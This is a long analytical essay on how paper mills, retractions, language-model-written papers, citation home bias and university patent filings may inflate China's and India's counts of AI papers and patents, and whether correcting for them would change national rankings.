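Nearly two thirds of the advertisements mention Scopus, presumably because many buyers need a paper in a listed journal. One seller in India mostly advertised textbooks, patents and registered designs, but also sold places on papers, nearly all in IEEE conference proceedings or small regional journals. None of the seven businesses mainly serves China, but Richardson and colleagues cite a 2013 investigation of a Chinese firm that charged between $1,600 and $26,300 for a place on a paper in a Web of Science journal.

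The mill still has to get the paper accepted. According to the *Journal of Global Health*'s *Guidelines for Authors*, editors reject most such papers, but some pass a careless review. Others go to reviewers the authors suggested, and these may be mill staff using invented email addresses.

Some editors also seem to cooperate. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, studied *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each article. They identified 45 suspicious editors, 0.25% of the total, who handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. *PLOS ONE* had also retracted papers that 25 of these editors had written themselves.

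Paper mills can switch journals when a database drops the ones they use. ARDA, a business in India, guarantees publication in the journals on its list, which grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. The database Scopus later dropped a third of its journals that were on ARDA's list in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. ARDA removed some of the dropped journals from its list and added new ones. Many articles in the journals it listed were off-topic, such as one on detecting malware in a special education journal.

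### How investigators find the papers

The best-known clue is the "tortured phrase". To get copied text past plagiarism software, a paper mill runs it through a program that replaces words with synonyms. The program doesn't recognise technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" may come out as "counterfeit consciousness". Investigators search the literature for such phrases, but only for those that someone has already noticed. The method probably works less well on recent papers, because a language model can reword a text without such mistakes. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* warns that generative AI may make some fabricated manuscripts harder to detect.

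Duplicated text and images are another clue. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers into clusters by the images they shared. Papers in the same cluster tended to come out at about the same time and from the same publishers, as expected if a mill produced them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the linked papers.

Investigators can also look for compromised peer review, in which someone has rigged the choice of reviewers or editors. Conference organisers choose the papers, so Richardson and colleagues treated each of 19,969 IEEE conferences since 2003 as a single editor. In 183 of them, papers with tortured phrases were more common than chance would explain. At least seven conference series had this excess every year they ran.

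The most direct evidence of paper mills in computing comes from advertisements. Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, note that researchers have rarely looked for paper mills in conference proceedings, even though conferences matter more than journals in some fields. Brainard (2026), in *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published*, reports that Abalkina's team found 4,407 titles of IEEE conference papers that suspected mills advertised between 2021 and 2025. Nearly half were later published. A place on an author list cost as little as $64. IEEE has retracted 66 of the papers, about 3% of those published.

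### Retraction rates by country

The best-known national retraction rates come from a 2023 analysis by *Nature*. Saudi Arabia has the highest rate, with 30.6 retractions per 10,000 papers, compared with 23.5 for China and 15.2 for India. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, *PLOS Biology*, 2025) cites these rates, and news stories often credit them to that study instead of to *Nature*.

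That analysis left out conference papers, according to a table note in *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026). This is a serious gap for computing. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found that, of IEEE's 10,094 retractions, 98% were conference papers and 92% had an author in China. China's rate would probably have been higher if the analysis had included conference papers.

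News Arena India's *Surge in retractions puts India's quality of research under lens* (2026) reports, from Retraction Watch's data, that journals retracted 887 papers from India in 2025. That was 21% of the world's retractions, though India publishes only about 5% of the world's papers. China had 1,701 retractions, according to Hiru News. Dividing these figures by each country's recent yearly output, about 292,000 papers for India and 1.2 million for China, gives roughly 30 retractions per 10,000 papers for India and 14 for China. These rates are crude, because most of the retracted papers came out in earlier years and the two output figures come from different sources, but they put India above China, the reverse of the order in the *Nature* analysis.

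A likely reason is that the older analysis included most of the Hindawi retractions, and 87% of Hindawi's retracted papers had an author in China. A single journal can also affect the figures. *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* (prabhakarpk, 2026), which gives a slightly higher count of that year's retractions, attributes 23% of them to one computing journal, the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems*. A country's retraction rate in a given year depends heavily on which journals its researchers published in and which of those journals investigated.

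### Why retractions also measure policing

Retraction rates differ far more between publishers than between countries. Oppenlaender found 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi. IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) both publish large numbers of computing conference papers, but IEEE's rate is 17.7 per 10,000 and ACM's is 5.7. Nearly all of ACM's 354 retractions came in one quarter of 2021, from two conferences, and none was for plagiarism. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". It is hard to believe that none of the more than 600,000 papers ACM has published contained plagiarism that deserved retraction.

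A country can have a low retraction rate because its researchers are honest or because no one checks their papers. Retraction Watch told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that rising retraction rates were a sign of progress but retractions were still too slow and too few. Reporters writing for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, found that 97% of 712 problematic genetics papers remained uncorrected. Not every retraction involves fraud, and The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates* (2026) attributes 60% of them to misconduct.

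Differences in policing don't seem to explain all of China's high retraction rate. China had the largest share of retractions at all ten publishers in Oppenlaender's study. Overall, it had 16.5% of their papers and 64.8% of their retractions. Even at Elsevier, where China's record was best, its share of retractions was nearly twice its share of papers. Publishers might check Chinese papers more closely than others, but all ten would have to do so to explain this pattern.

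### How common are paper-mill papers?

Estimates of the share of papers that are fraudulent range from well under 1% to nearly half, mostly because they measure different things. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites an estimate that mills produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts submitted to journals from 2019 to 2021. Journals reject many of the manuscripts they receive.

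The largest study of suspected fraud in published papers covers cancer research. According to QUT (2026), the Australian university whose researchers led the work, a program found that more than 250,000 of 2.6 million cancer papers, about 10%, resembled papers that journals had retracted on suspicion of fabrication. A similar writing style doesn't prove that a paper is fake, since some authors may have copied a common template.

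Richardson and colleagues compiled 32,786 suspected paper-mill products from all fields. Their annual number doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all papers doubled every 15 years. Better detection could explain some of that growth. Zimmer (2025) reports in the *New York Times* that the team estimates the true number may be 100 times larger. That would be about 3.3 million papers, or 6% of the articles published in ten years at the 2020 rate.

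For computing, the evidence is thinner:

- The 2,000 or so advertised papers that appeared in IEEE proceedings are about 0.4% of what IEEE's conferences would publish in five years at their average pace since 2003. This is a minimum, because it includes only papers whose advertisements the researchers found and could match.
- *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tortured phrases in two of 101 papers. With so small a sample, the true share in this field could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.
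- Ioannidis and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 18 misconduct retractions per 10,000 papers in computing and electrical engineering, double the rate in the life sciences.

Paper mills also seem to have moved towards computing. *Tracking the Retracted* (Price, 2026) describes a study of retracted paper-mill articles in which the most common connected keywords changed from terms such as "cancer" in 2011–2016 to "model", "data" and "algorithm" in 2021–2024. The many retractions from Hindawi's computing journals may have caused part of this change.

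A few percent is therefore a reasonable guess for AI papers worldwide, and 10% is possible. The share could be much higher in some countries. In a survey cited by Richardson and colleagues, 46.7% of medical residents in southwest China admitted to buying or selling papers, writing papers for others or having others write theirs. The survey didn't cover AI researchers, but it suggests that a world average may not apply to China.

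### Would removing the fakes change the ranking?

One can avoid choosing an estimate by asking how many papers would have to be fake for the ranking to change. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, China has 17.76% of AI papers, India 7.55% and the United States 7.29%. For China to fall to the American level, one would have to strike out

(17.76 − 7.29) / 17.76 = 59%

of its papers. For India, the figure is (7.55 − 7.29) / 7.55, or just over 3%.

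The calculation assumes that every American paper is genuine and ignores the 39% of papers with no known country. The first assumption favours the United States, because if some American papers are fake too, China and India would have to lose more.

| Share of US papers struck out | Share of China's papers needed to draw level | Share of India's papers needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 3.4% |
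| 2% | 60% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 61% | 8.3% |

No estimate of fraud comes close to the 59% needed to bring China level with the United States. Even if 46% of China's AI papers were fake, the top of the range for submissions, China would still have a 9.6% share, against 7.3% for the United States. The required percentage is higher in Hung's figures for 2025, where China has three times the American share, so two thirds of its papers would have to be fake. Bringing China level with Europe, which has 11.05% in Stanford HAI's figures, would take much less fraud, but 38% of China's papers would still have to be fake.

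The same test works for genuine but unnecessary papers. Suppose 10% of China's papers are fake and a third of the rest exist only because researchers split studies into several papers, a practice called salami slicing. Removing both groups cuts China's total by 40% and leaves it with 10.7%, still well above the United States. Fraud and salami slicing could greatly exaggerate China's lead, but they are very unlikely to have created it.

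India's lead of about 670 papers is much less secure. It would disappear if the share of fake papers were about 3.5 percentage points higher in India than in the United States, a difference well within the range of the estimates. Removing only known retractions would still leave India ahead, because at 15.2 retractions per 10,000 papers it would lose about 30 of its 19,500 AI papers.

### Machine-written text

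Computing researchers took up language models early. Jacobs (2025), in *One-fifth of computer science papers may include AI content*, reported that a study of more than a million papers found signs of changes by a language model in up to 22.5% of computing abstracts. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) puts the share of papers with such signs across all fields at about 10% in 2024.

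These percentages can't be added to F, because a researcher who runs a real experiment and has a model correct the English has published a real paper. This help is especially useful to people who struggle to write in English. Stanford HAI counts only English papers, so a Chinese engineer who uses a model to publish in English instead of Chinese adds one paper to China's total without doing any more research, which raises d in the formula but not F.

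Models also make it easy to publish papers of no value. According to Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, a repost of a *Nature* news story, the German researcher Raphael Wimmer used an OpenAI tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment that had never taken place. The International Conference on Machine Learning received more than 24,000 submissions in 2026, over twice as many as in 2025. Most rejected papers don't disappear, since their authors can submit them to a less selective conference or post them online.

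Invented references are better evidence of carelessness than writing style is, because an author who checked the references would have noticed. Retraction Watch mentions an analysis that found invented references in one in 277 papers that the biomedical database PubMed listed in 2026.

### The new rules

Since October 2025, the computing section of arXiv has required review articles (summaries of other people's work) and position papers (arguments for an opinion) to be accepted by a journal or conference first. Language models can write both kinds of paper without any new experiment.

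A rule that covers only review papers may miss most machine-written papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied two detection methods to computing papers posted to arXiv from 2023 to 2025. The methods classed 20% to 21% of review papers as machine-written, compared with 11% to 14% of other papers. The other papers still accounted for most of the machine-written total because arXiv has far more of them.

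Changes at arXiv can directly affect national counts, because about 62,500 of the AI papers in Stanford HAI's 2024 total are in repositories such as arXiv, which do not peer-review papers. If arXiv rejects a review article that no journal will publish, the article is left out of the count.

Conferences have relied more on disclosure. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of language models and warned that it could reject papers that hid extensive use. Disclosure helps reviewers but doesn't limit the number of papers, since an author can disclose using a model and still submit ten papers instead of two.

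### Valid results in bulk

AI systems can also produce research that is correct and new, including computer-checked mathematical proofs. Suppose a group of five researchers used to publish ten papers a year and now directs AI agents that produce 100 valid ones. If each paper reports a separate result, this is not publication inflation as defined here, because research has grown as fast as the number of papers. A retraction penalty or a fraud detector would rightly remove none of them.

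The count would still measure something different. It used to depend on how many trained researchers a country had, which takes decades to change. With AI agents, it depends more on who can pay for them and wants to publish the results. The credit also goes to the country where the authors work, even if they rent the AI system from a company abroad. Seven such groups in the United States would publish about 630 more papers a year, almost enough to erase India's lead.

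## Whether citations correct the count

Few researchers have a reason to cite fake papers or thinly sliced ones, so an analyst who weights papers by their citations can hope to undo much of the inflation without first finding the bad papers. Under this method, a country with 1,000 uncited papers scores zero, while a country with ten papers cited 100 times each scores 1,000.

Citation counts are harder to inflate than paper counts because authors need other people to cite their work, but those people may also have reasons to inflate the count. Some Indian universities pay for citations, and China's 2006 science plan set a target for them. Colleagues may also cite one another as a courtesy. The effect on a country's ranking depends on whether researchers in some countries favour their compatriots much more than researchers elsewhere do.

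### Home bias in leading journals

*Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) covers 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 journals that rank in the top tenth of their field on two citation-based measures. It uses fractional counting and traces 202 million citations to these articles from papers anywhere in Web of Science.

Chinese papers supplied 57.2% of the citations to Chinese articles. That alone doesn't prove bias, because a country that publishes many papers will supply many of everyone's citations. Qiu and colleagues therefore define home bias as the part that size does not explain:

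home bias = home share of a country's citations − its share of world publications

| Country | Home share of citations | Share of world publications | Home bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3% |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2% |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9% |

The middle column can be calculated from the other two. If citations depended only on size, Chinese papers would have supplied about 15% of the citations to Chinese articles, but they supplied nearly four times that. Iran and India tie for second at 23.2%.

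Qiu and colleagues correct the totals by keeping all foreign citations and reducing home citations to the level that size predicts. China received 16.9 million citations, 7.2 million from abroad and 9.7 million from home. Multiplying the home citations by 14.9/57.2, or 0.26, leaves 2.5 million, for a corrected total of about 9.75 million. Multiplying the original total by one minus the home bias is quicker and gives the same answer.

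Before the correction, Britain had 13.8 million citations and Germany 12.2 million. Their home bias is much smaller than China's, so they lose fewer citations and both overtake China, which falls from second place to fourth. The United States stays far ahead, although its count drops from about 81 million to about 68 million.

The correction treats every home citation above the benchmark as worthless, and China's fall depends on this assumption. China would drop below Britain's original total only if at least 43% of its excess home citations deserved no credit, and below Germany's only if at least 66% did. If a third of them deserved no credit, China would stay in second place.

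The ranking also covers two decades of articles, not just recent ones. China's share of the articles in these journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8% over the period, so its articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. This also lowers its citations per paper, on which it ranks 14th before the correction and 20th after it.

### Robustness checks and computer science

Qiu and colleagues tried several other ways of measuring home bias. China still had the largest home bias when they based the benchmark only on foreign citations, and when they measured a country's size by citations instead of papers. Countries that are close together cite each other more, but distance did not explain the result, and neither did language or the growth of particular fields in particular countries.

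They report that China's home bias is at least seven times that of the average country. This average gives equal weight to nearly 190 countries, many with very few scientists. China's home bias is 1.8 times that of India and Iran, which is a more useful comparison.

China has the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science. Iran's is larger in space science, and Brazil's is larger in pharmacology. China's home bias is greatest in chemistry, geoscience and materials science, not in computer science. Correcting each field separately did not change the overall ranking of countries.

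The computer science result rests on little data. According to the appendix of an earlier version, *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024), the field contributes 14 journals and 59,228 articles, less than 2% of the total. The sample also excludes conference proceedings, and a result for 14 computing journals may not hold for the leading AI conferences, because researchers everywhere read their papers.

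### Why researchers cite their compatriots

Authors can have good reason to cite work from their own country. If Chinese laboratories lead a subject, most of the work worth citing on it is Chinese, and a Chinese author who cites it is not favouring anyone. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024) found that 72% of 98 countries cited themselves more than expected in 2017, and that a rise in a country's self-preference tended to go with stronger national science. If home citations were mostly favours, one would expect the opposite relationship.

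Correcting for broad fields can't remove this effect, because countries also specialise within computer science. If Chinese researchers concentrate on computer vision and Americans on language models, each group will cite its own country more, even if every author cites the most relevant papers.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether Chinese home citations are less relevant. For 74,216 articles by 751 elite chemists outside the United States, they used a program to compare titles, abstracts and keywords and classify whether each citing paper was on a related topic. In a country with as little home bias as Denmark, a home citation was about eight percentage points more likely to be on a related topic than a foreign one. At China's level of home bias, this advantage fell to about four points, and a separate estimate for China was not distinguishable from zero.

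This result implies only that Chinese home citations are about as relevant as foreign ones, which is a weak reason to discard three quarters of them. The published article nevertheless treats the result as support for discounting home citations in countries with a large home bias.

Relevance may also be the wrong test. Zhicheng Lin, a researcher who has worked with scientists in China, gave an example in a comment on Noahpinion's *Is the West falling behind in science?*, an economics blog post that discusses the study. Lin asked a Chinese co-author why their paper cited one senior professor several times, and gathered that the aim was to please a powerful colleague. The citations were relevant, but some were unnecessary. A program that compares topics would not flag such citations.

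Home bias can also be high because foreigners cite a country too little. In the earlier version of *Paper Tiger?*, Qiu and colleagues looked at the reference lists of articles in top journals and found that China's home bias was in line with that of the average country. Chinese authors in these journals do not seem unusually reluctant to cite foreign work, and the imbalance appears instead in who cites them.

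The same researchers had studied this in chemistry. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2021) matched 1,855 articles by highly cited chemists in China with 2,902 by highly cited chemists in other countries, excluding the United States. The matched articles came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and of citations from outside the United States. American researchers cited the Chinese articles 32% less, and the gap was larger without matching. It disappeared for Chinese chemists who had trained entirely in the United States and was twice as large in subfields with many retraction scandals. In a later version of the study, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) estimated that American researchers cited Chinese articles only half as often as those from other countries.

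If all foreign researchers undercited China by 32%, correcting for this would reduce the home share of China's citations from 57.2% to 47.6% and its home bias from 42.3% to about 33%, still well above India's. The 32% may also be too high, because the citations used for matching include those from China. If Chinese researchers overcite their compatriots, the matching would pair Chinese articles with slightly better foreign ones, and Americans would have good reason to cite the Chinese articles less.

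### Is China's home bias rising or falling?

Qiu and colleagues report that China's home bias has risen steadily from 28.5% in 2000. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, report that it has fallen. They used about 45 million Web of Science papers from 1980 to 2025. To estimate how many home citations to expect by chance, they randomly shuffled the links between papers, keeping the years involved and each paper's number of references and citations the same. They then divided the actual share of home citations by the expected share, rather than subtracting the expected share from it.

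In their data too, more than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China, and the share is still growing. But China's ratio of actual to expected home citations has fallen for about 15 years and is comparatively low among the five countries they studied (China, the United States, India, Britain and Germany).

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the arithmetic. Suppose a Chinese paper is always eight times as likely as a foreign paper to cite a given Chinese article, and only China's size changes.

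| China's share of world publications | Home share of its citations | Actual minus expected | Actual divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.6% | 24.6 points | 5.9 |
| 15% | 58.5% | 43.5 points | 3.9 |
| 25% | 72.7% | 47.7 points | 2.9 |

The difference nearly doubles and the ratio falls by half, even though citation habits have not changed. Both reported trends could result from China's growth alone, so neither is good evidence that Chinese researchers have become more or less inclined to cite one another. Noahpinion had suggested that the subtraction might not fully remove the effect of size, since small European countries came out lowest.

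A measure that avoids this problem divides home citations per home paper by foreign citations per foreign paper. With the figures from *Paper tiger?*, China's result is

(57.2 / 14.9) / (42.8 / 85.1) = 7.6

The same calculation gives 9.8 for India and 2.2 for the United States. Chinese researchers favour Chinese articles far more than Americans favour American ones, but Indian researchers favour Indian articles even more. China is the extreme case only when the benchmark is subtracted. Subtraction is the right way to correct a citation total, because it gives the part of the total that exceeds the benchmark, but it is a poor guide to how researchers in different countries behave.

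### Citations to AI papers

None of these studies isolates AI. Three kinds of evidence do, and they disagree about China.

| | Share of papers, Stanford HAI, 2024 | Share of citations, Stanford HAI, 2024 | Share of papers, Hung, 2025 | Share of high-impact papers, Hung, 2025 | Papers in top 100, Stanford HAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 20.6% | about 38% | about 48% | 41 |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.6% | 15–16% | 13–14% | 46 |
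| Europe (EU in Hung) | 11.1% | 19.5% | 15–16% | 13–14% | not given |
| India | 7.6% | not given | about 13% | about 8% | 4 |

Hung calls a paper "high-impact" if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of AI papers. These two columns show shares of the combined output of the EU and 11 countries, so the figures are higher than the shares of world output given earlier. Only China has a clearly larger share of high-impact papers than of all papers. A Chinese AI paper is about 1.45 times as likely as an American one to be high-impact.

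In Stanford HAI's figures, by contrast, China's share of citations is 1.16 times its share of papers, while the ratio for the United States is 1.73. The average American paper therefore receives about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Europe's ratio, 1.76, is slightly higher than the American one.

China, Europe and the United States all have a larger share of citations than of papers in Stanford HAI's data, partly because 39% of the papers have no known country and probably receive few citations. When the unknown share nearly doubled in 2024, the reported American share of papers fell by about a fifth, but the American share of citations only fell from 13.0% to 12.6%. China's ratio of citation share to paper share, 1.16, therefore doesn't mean that its papers get more citations than average. Comparing China with the United States is safer, provided the papers with no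 known country haven't distorted one country's figures much more than the other's.

A more important reason for the conflict is that a few famous papers can make up most of the total citations but have little effect on the share of papers in the top quarter. Suppose two countries each publish 100 papers, and a paper needs ten citations to reach the top quarter. In the first country, 30 papers get 12 citations each and the rest get none, for a total of 360. In the second, 18 papers get 12 citations each, two get 300 each and the rest get none, for a total of 816. The second country has more than twice as many citations, but only 20 papers in the top quarter compared with the first country's 30.

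Judging by the top 100, the United States seems to resemble the second country. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 46 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024 and China with 41, although China published far more papers overall. The American count has fallen from 64 in 2021, when China had 33. The counts for all countries add up to more than 100 because Stanford HAI uses full counting.

Hong Kong is counted separately and has 15 papers in the top 100. Some of these presumably also have authors in mainland China and are already among China's 41. If at least six are not, counting Hong Kong as part of China would give China more of the top 100 than the United States.

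Hung also found that the average Chinese AI paper had about 38 citations in 2025 and the average American one about 15. Famous papers can't explain why this disagrees with Stanford HAI's totals, because an average includes them. The figure of 38 also looks implausible if it refers to papers published in 2025, as the layout of the series suggests. Those papers had at most about a year to collect citations before Hung downloaded the data in early 2026. By comparison, the articles in *Paper tiger?* average 54, and they are all from top journals and many are over a decade old. Hung's figure seems more likely to come from a database error or a few extreme records.

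The high-impact share is more credible, but it could also be partly due to home bias. A paper doesn't need many citations to reach the top quarter, so a few from colleagues can lift it over the threshold, though they are unlikely to get it into the top 100. Hung also warns that citations measure influence, not quality.

### An older comparison with conferences

The CSET study *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* compared citations with conference acceptance, which doesn't depend on who later cites a paper. In 2010 China published half as many papers as the United States in the most cited 5% of AI research, but by 2019 the two countries were level.

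At 13 top AI conferences, China's share of papers rose from 13% to 31% over the same years, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. So China matched the United States in highly cited papers when it had only three fifths as many papers at these conferences. Citations from within China may account for some of this gap, since they made up 65% of the citations to highly cited Chinese AI papers. Deng and colleagues cite a Japanese study that found a similar figure for all fields, with 62% of the citations to China's most cited tenth of papers coming from China, compared with 24% for the United States.

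Conferences are not a neutral standard either, because travel costs, visas and the organisers' interests can all keep good papers away. CSET also found that highly cited Chinese work clustered in computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses, while highly cited American work clustered in new deep learning methods and in AI ethics and safety. Almost a quarter of each country's highly cited papers in 2019 were joint work between the two, so some of the apparent competition was collaboration.

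These figures are now seven years old, so they are a poor guide to who leads today. They still show that China's rise in AI went beyond citations, because its share of papers more than doubled at conferences where Chinese authors could not simply vote to accept one another's papers.

### What citations show about China and India

Citations show that most of China's AI papers do not lack substance. Correcting Stanford HAI's citation shares for the home bias reported in *Paper tiger?* removes more than two fifths of China's citations, but still leaves China with 11.9% and the United States with 10.6%. This calculation is rough because the home bias figures cover all fields and earlier years.

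Citations can't settle whether China or the United States does better AI research, because two sources disagree about whether a typical Chinese paper has more or less influence than a typical American one. In one, China has 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States but 1.6 times as many citations, 1.1 times as many after the correction, and 0.9 times as many papers in the top 100. In Hung's data, China's lead grows from about 2.5 times for all papers to about 3.6 times for high-impact ones.

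The evidence on India is thinner but more consistent. India has about as many AI papers as the United States, but only four of the top 100, and its share of high-impact papers is roughly three fifths of the American share. Payments for citations and a strong preference for citing Indian work should both push these numbers up. Because they are low anyway, India's shortfall is more believable than a good result would have been. Indian researchers may still do excellent work that few people cite, but India's AI papers have less influence than American ones despite the similar count.

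## Patents: applications, grants and what they show

Many patent statistics count applications that no examiner has read, and governments have rewarded patents in much the same way as papers. Both practices weaken Premise 3, which is that citations or patents correct the distortion that remains in paper counts. Patents seem suited to this because they cost money and an examiner has to approve them. The choice of measure also affects China's lead, which is much larger in AI patents than in AI papers.

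### From application to use

A company, university or individual files an application, which describes the invention and sets out in "claims" what the patent would protect. The patent office later publishes the application, automatically after 18 months in India, according to ThePrint's *Private universities filed 32x more patents than govt universities* (2026). An examiner checks whether the invention is new, whether a specialist would have found it obvious, and whether industry can use it. If the office grants the patent, the owner can keep it in force for up to 20 years by paying renewal fees, but may never use the invention.

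| Stage | What has happened | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Someone has described an invention and paid a fee | Patent filings |
| Publication | The office has disclosed the application | Patents published |
| Grant | An examiner has accepted the invention as new, inventive and useful | Patents granted |
| Renewal | The owner still pays to keep the patent | Patents in force |
| Use | The owner reports using the invention commercially | Patents "worked" |

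The April 2026 edition of Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patents submitted* counts applications only up to 2021, while Stanford HAI counts grants up to 2024.

Statistics on patent use are rare, but India requires owners to report it. In *The Illusion of Innovation*, Srivastava (2026) writes that owners reported using 9,616 of the 115,916 patents in force in 2021–22, or 8%. The India Forum's *India's IP Surge* (2026) puts the share at 1.6% in 2024–25. Actual use probably fell much less. The patent office had granted more than 100,000 patents the year before, and few owners can bring an invention to market that quickly. Owners also filed reports for fewer than 5% of patents, so the figure misses any unreported use.

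Sources also differ in which country they credit with a patent. Suppose an engineer in Bengaluru invents something for Samsung, which files first in the United States. NCSES (2026), the US government's science statistics agency, would credit India, where the inventor lives. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, would credit South Korea, where the applicant is based. Our World in Data would credit the United States, where the application was first filed. Stanford HAI's charts list the European Patent Office alongside countries, which suggests that Stanford credits the country whose office grants the patent.

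### Why Indian universities file so many applications

India's commerce minister said in March 2026 that patent filings had grown by nearly 215% in a decade, and attributed this to young people's zeal for innovation. Universities and colleges account for most of the recent growth. According to The India Forum, applications of Indian origin rose from 23,527 in 2020–21 to 68,201 in 2024–25, while those from educational institutions rose from 11,150 to 45,776. By these figures, educational institutions account for 78% of the increase. The government gave Parliament a lower figure for their 2024–25 applications, 37,679, which reduces their share to 59%.

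NIRF, the government's university ranking, gives marks for patents as well as for papers:

IPP = 5 × f(PP)

IPG = 10 × f(PG)

PP is the number of patents published over the previous three years and PG is the number granted. As with papers, f converts each number into a fraction of the available marks. In NIRF's main ranking, published patents are worth up to 1.5 points of the final score and grants up to 3. Its separate innovation ranking gives up to 15 marks for published patents, 25 for grants and only 10 for selling or licensing inventions.

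A university can therefore earn marks with applications that no examiner would accept, as long as it waits for them to be published. The India Forum gives the example of a university that files 1,000 applications, receives 20 grants and earns 1,020 points, while a rival with 50 applications and 20 grants earns 70. The example exaggerates the incentive, because NIRF gives at most five marks for published patents in the main ranking. If those marks are proportional to a university's percentile, rising from the 60th to the 95th adds 1.75 marks, or about half a point in the final score.

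Half a point is small, but the applications are cheap to file. Since 2021, recognised private institutions have received the same 80% cut in official fees as public ones. They can also use a faster examination track.

ThePrint reports the results for 2024–25 from the figures tabled in Parliament:

| Institutions | Applications | Grants | Grants as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 private | 19,540 | 399 | 2% |
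| Top 50 government | 615 | 193 | 31% |

The number of government applications looks low. The 23 Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) alone filed 1,106, according to an analysis of the patent office's 2023–24 report cited by Srivastava. Either the IITs' filings fell sharply or the two sources count government institutions differently. Either way, private institutions file many times more applications than government ones.

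### Why a year's grants don't match its applications

The percentages in the table are not success rates, because examination takes time and most grants in a given year go to applications from earlier years. Suppose a university files 100 applications in its first year and doubles the number every year, and the patent office grants half of them, each three years after filing. In the fourth year the university files 800 applications and receives 50 grants, which is about 6%, although half of its applications succeed.

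The national figures are even less reliable as success rates. In 2023–24 the Indian office granted 103,057 patents, or 112 for every 100 new applications, while clearing a backlog. The next year, grants fell by 67% to 33,504, partly because the office was late in recruiting examiners.

Growth in filings can explain part of the gap in success rates between private and government institutions. Applications from all educational institutions roughly quadrupled between 2020–21 and 2024–25. If private applications grew at that rate and examination takes four years, the private success rate would be about 8% instead of 2%. To match the government rate of 31%, private applications would have had to grow 15-fold while government applications stayed level.

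Totals over many years are a better guide. Qazi (2026), in *Galgotias University*, compiled these totals by searching the patent office's website for each institution's usual name, so the numbers are approximate.

| Institution | Published applications | Grants | Grants as a share of published applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| IITs combined | 10,660 | 6,675 | 63% |
| Lovely Professional University | about 7,500 | 219 | 3% |
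| Saveetha Institute | 4,830 | 36 | 0.7% |
| JAIN University | 3,264 | 30 | 0.9% |
| Galgotias University | 2,297 | 24 | 1% |
| Siksha 'O' Anusandhan | 1,004 | 59 | 6% |

*Rising Patent Filing in India*, by the software industry association Nasscom, reports a similar contrast for AI patents. Among India's 15 largest filers of AI patents, the academic institutions had received grants on 1.1% of their applications and the companies on 44.1%. Many of the academic applications are probably too recent for a decision, so the 1.1% will probably rise. But even if 90% of the academic applications were still pending and none of the companies' were, the institutions would have succeeded on only 11% of their decided applications, a quarter of the companies' rate. The evidence for a large gap is therefore fairly strong, though 15 filers can't represent every Indian university.

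Nasscom also reports a more hopeful view from patent specialists, who see the filings as a sign that colleges are learning how patents work. Grants to educational institutions rose from 816 in 2022–23 to 2,721 in 2024–25, but the top 50 private institutions received only 399 of the 2024–25 grants.

### The Galgotias ointment and pen

Galgotias University, a private university near Delhi, became the best-known example of a university with many patent applications and few grants in February 2026. At the India AI Impact Summit, it displayed a commercially available robotic dog made by a Chinese company as its own product. The university had to withdraw from the summit and blamed a staff member who hadn't known where the robot came from. Journalists then looked at its patents. It had filed 2,297 applications since 2011, more than IIT Bombay or IIT Madras, and received 24 grants. It filed 1,089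 of them in 2022–23 alone. Even if the patent office had not yet decided any of those, the 24 grants would be only 2% of the remaining applications.

NIRF nevertheless placed Galgotias between 11th and 50th in its innovation ranking.

Srivastava, a law student who has worked as a patent analyst, examined two of the university's applications in detail. One, from 2019, was for an ointment that combined etoricoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, with basil extract, aloe vera and other ingredients. The office refused it in February 2026, after the university had cut its ten claims to three. Earlier documents described etoricoxib in preparations for the skin, and basil was also known to reduce inflammation. The office concluded that combining the two had, predictably, only added their effects together. The university had compared its ointment with the separate ingredients and a standard drug, but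 not with the most similar earlier preparation.

The second application, from March 2024, was for a pen that measures the writer's temperature, blood oxygen and other signs of health and sends the data to a phone. An examiner raised objections in October 2025, including that the term "health monitor sensor" was too vague. The office granted the patent eight weeks later. Srivastava needed only a few minutes with free databases to find an earlier Samsung application for a stylus with nearly the same features. The differences were minor, such as the pen showing health alerts itself instead of on a connected device.

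These two cases show that a grant is weaker evidence than it seems, because an examiner may miss an earlier invention and competitors may not care enough to challenge the patent. The cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how often the office makes mistakes. The university now gets marks for the pen's grant as well as for publication.

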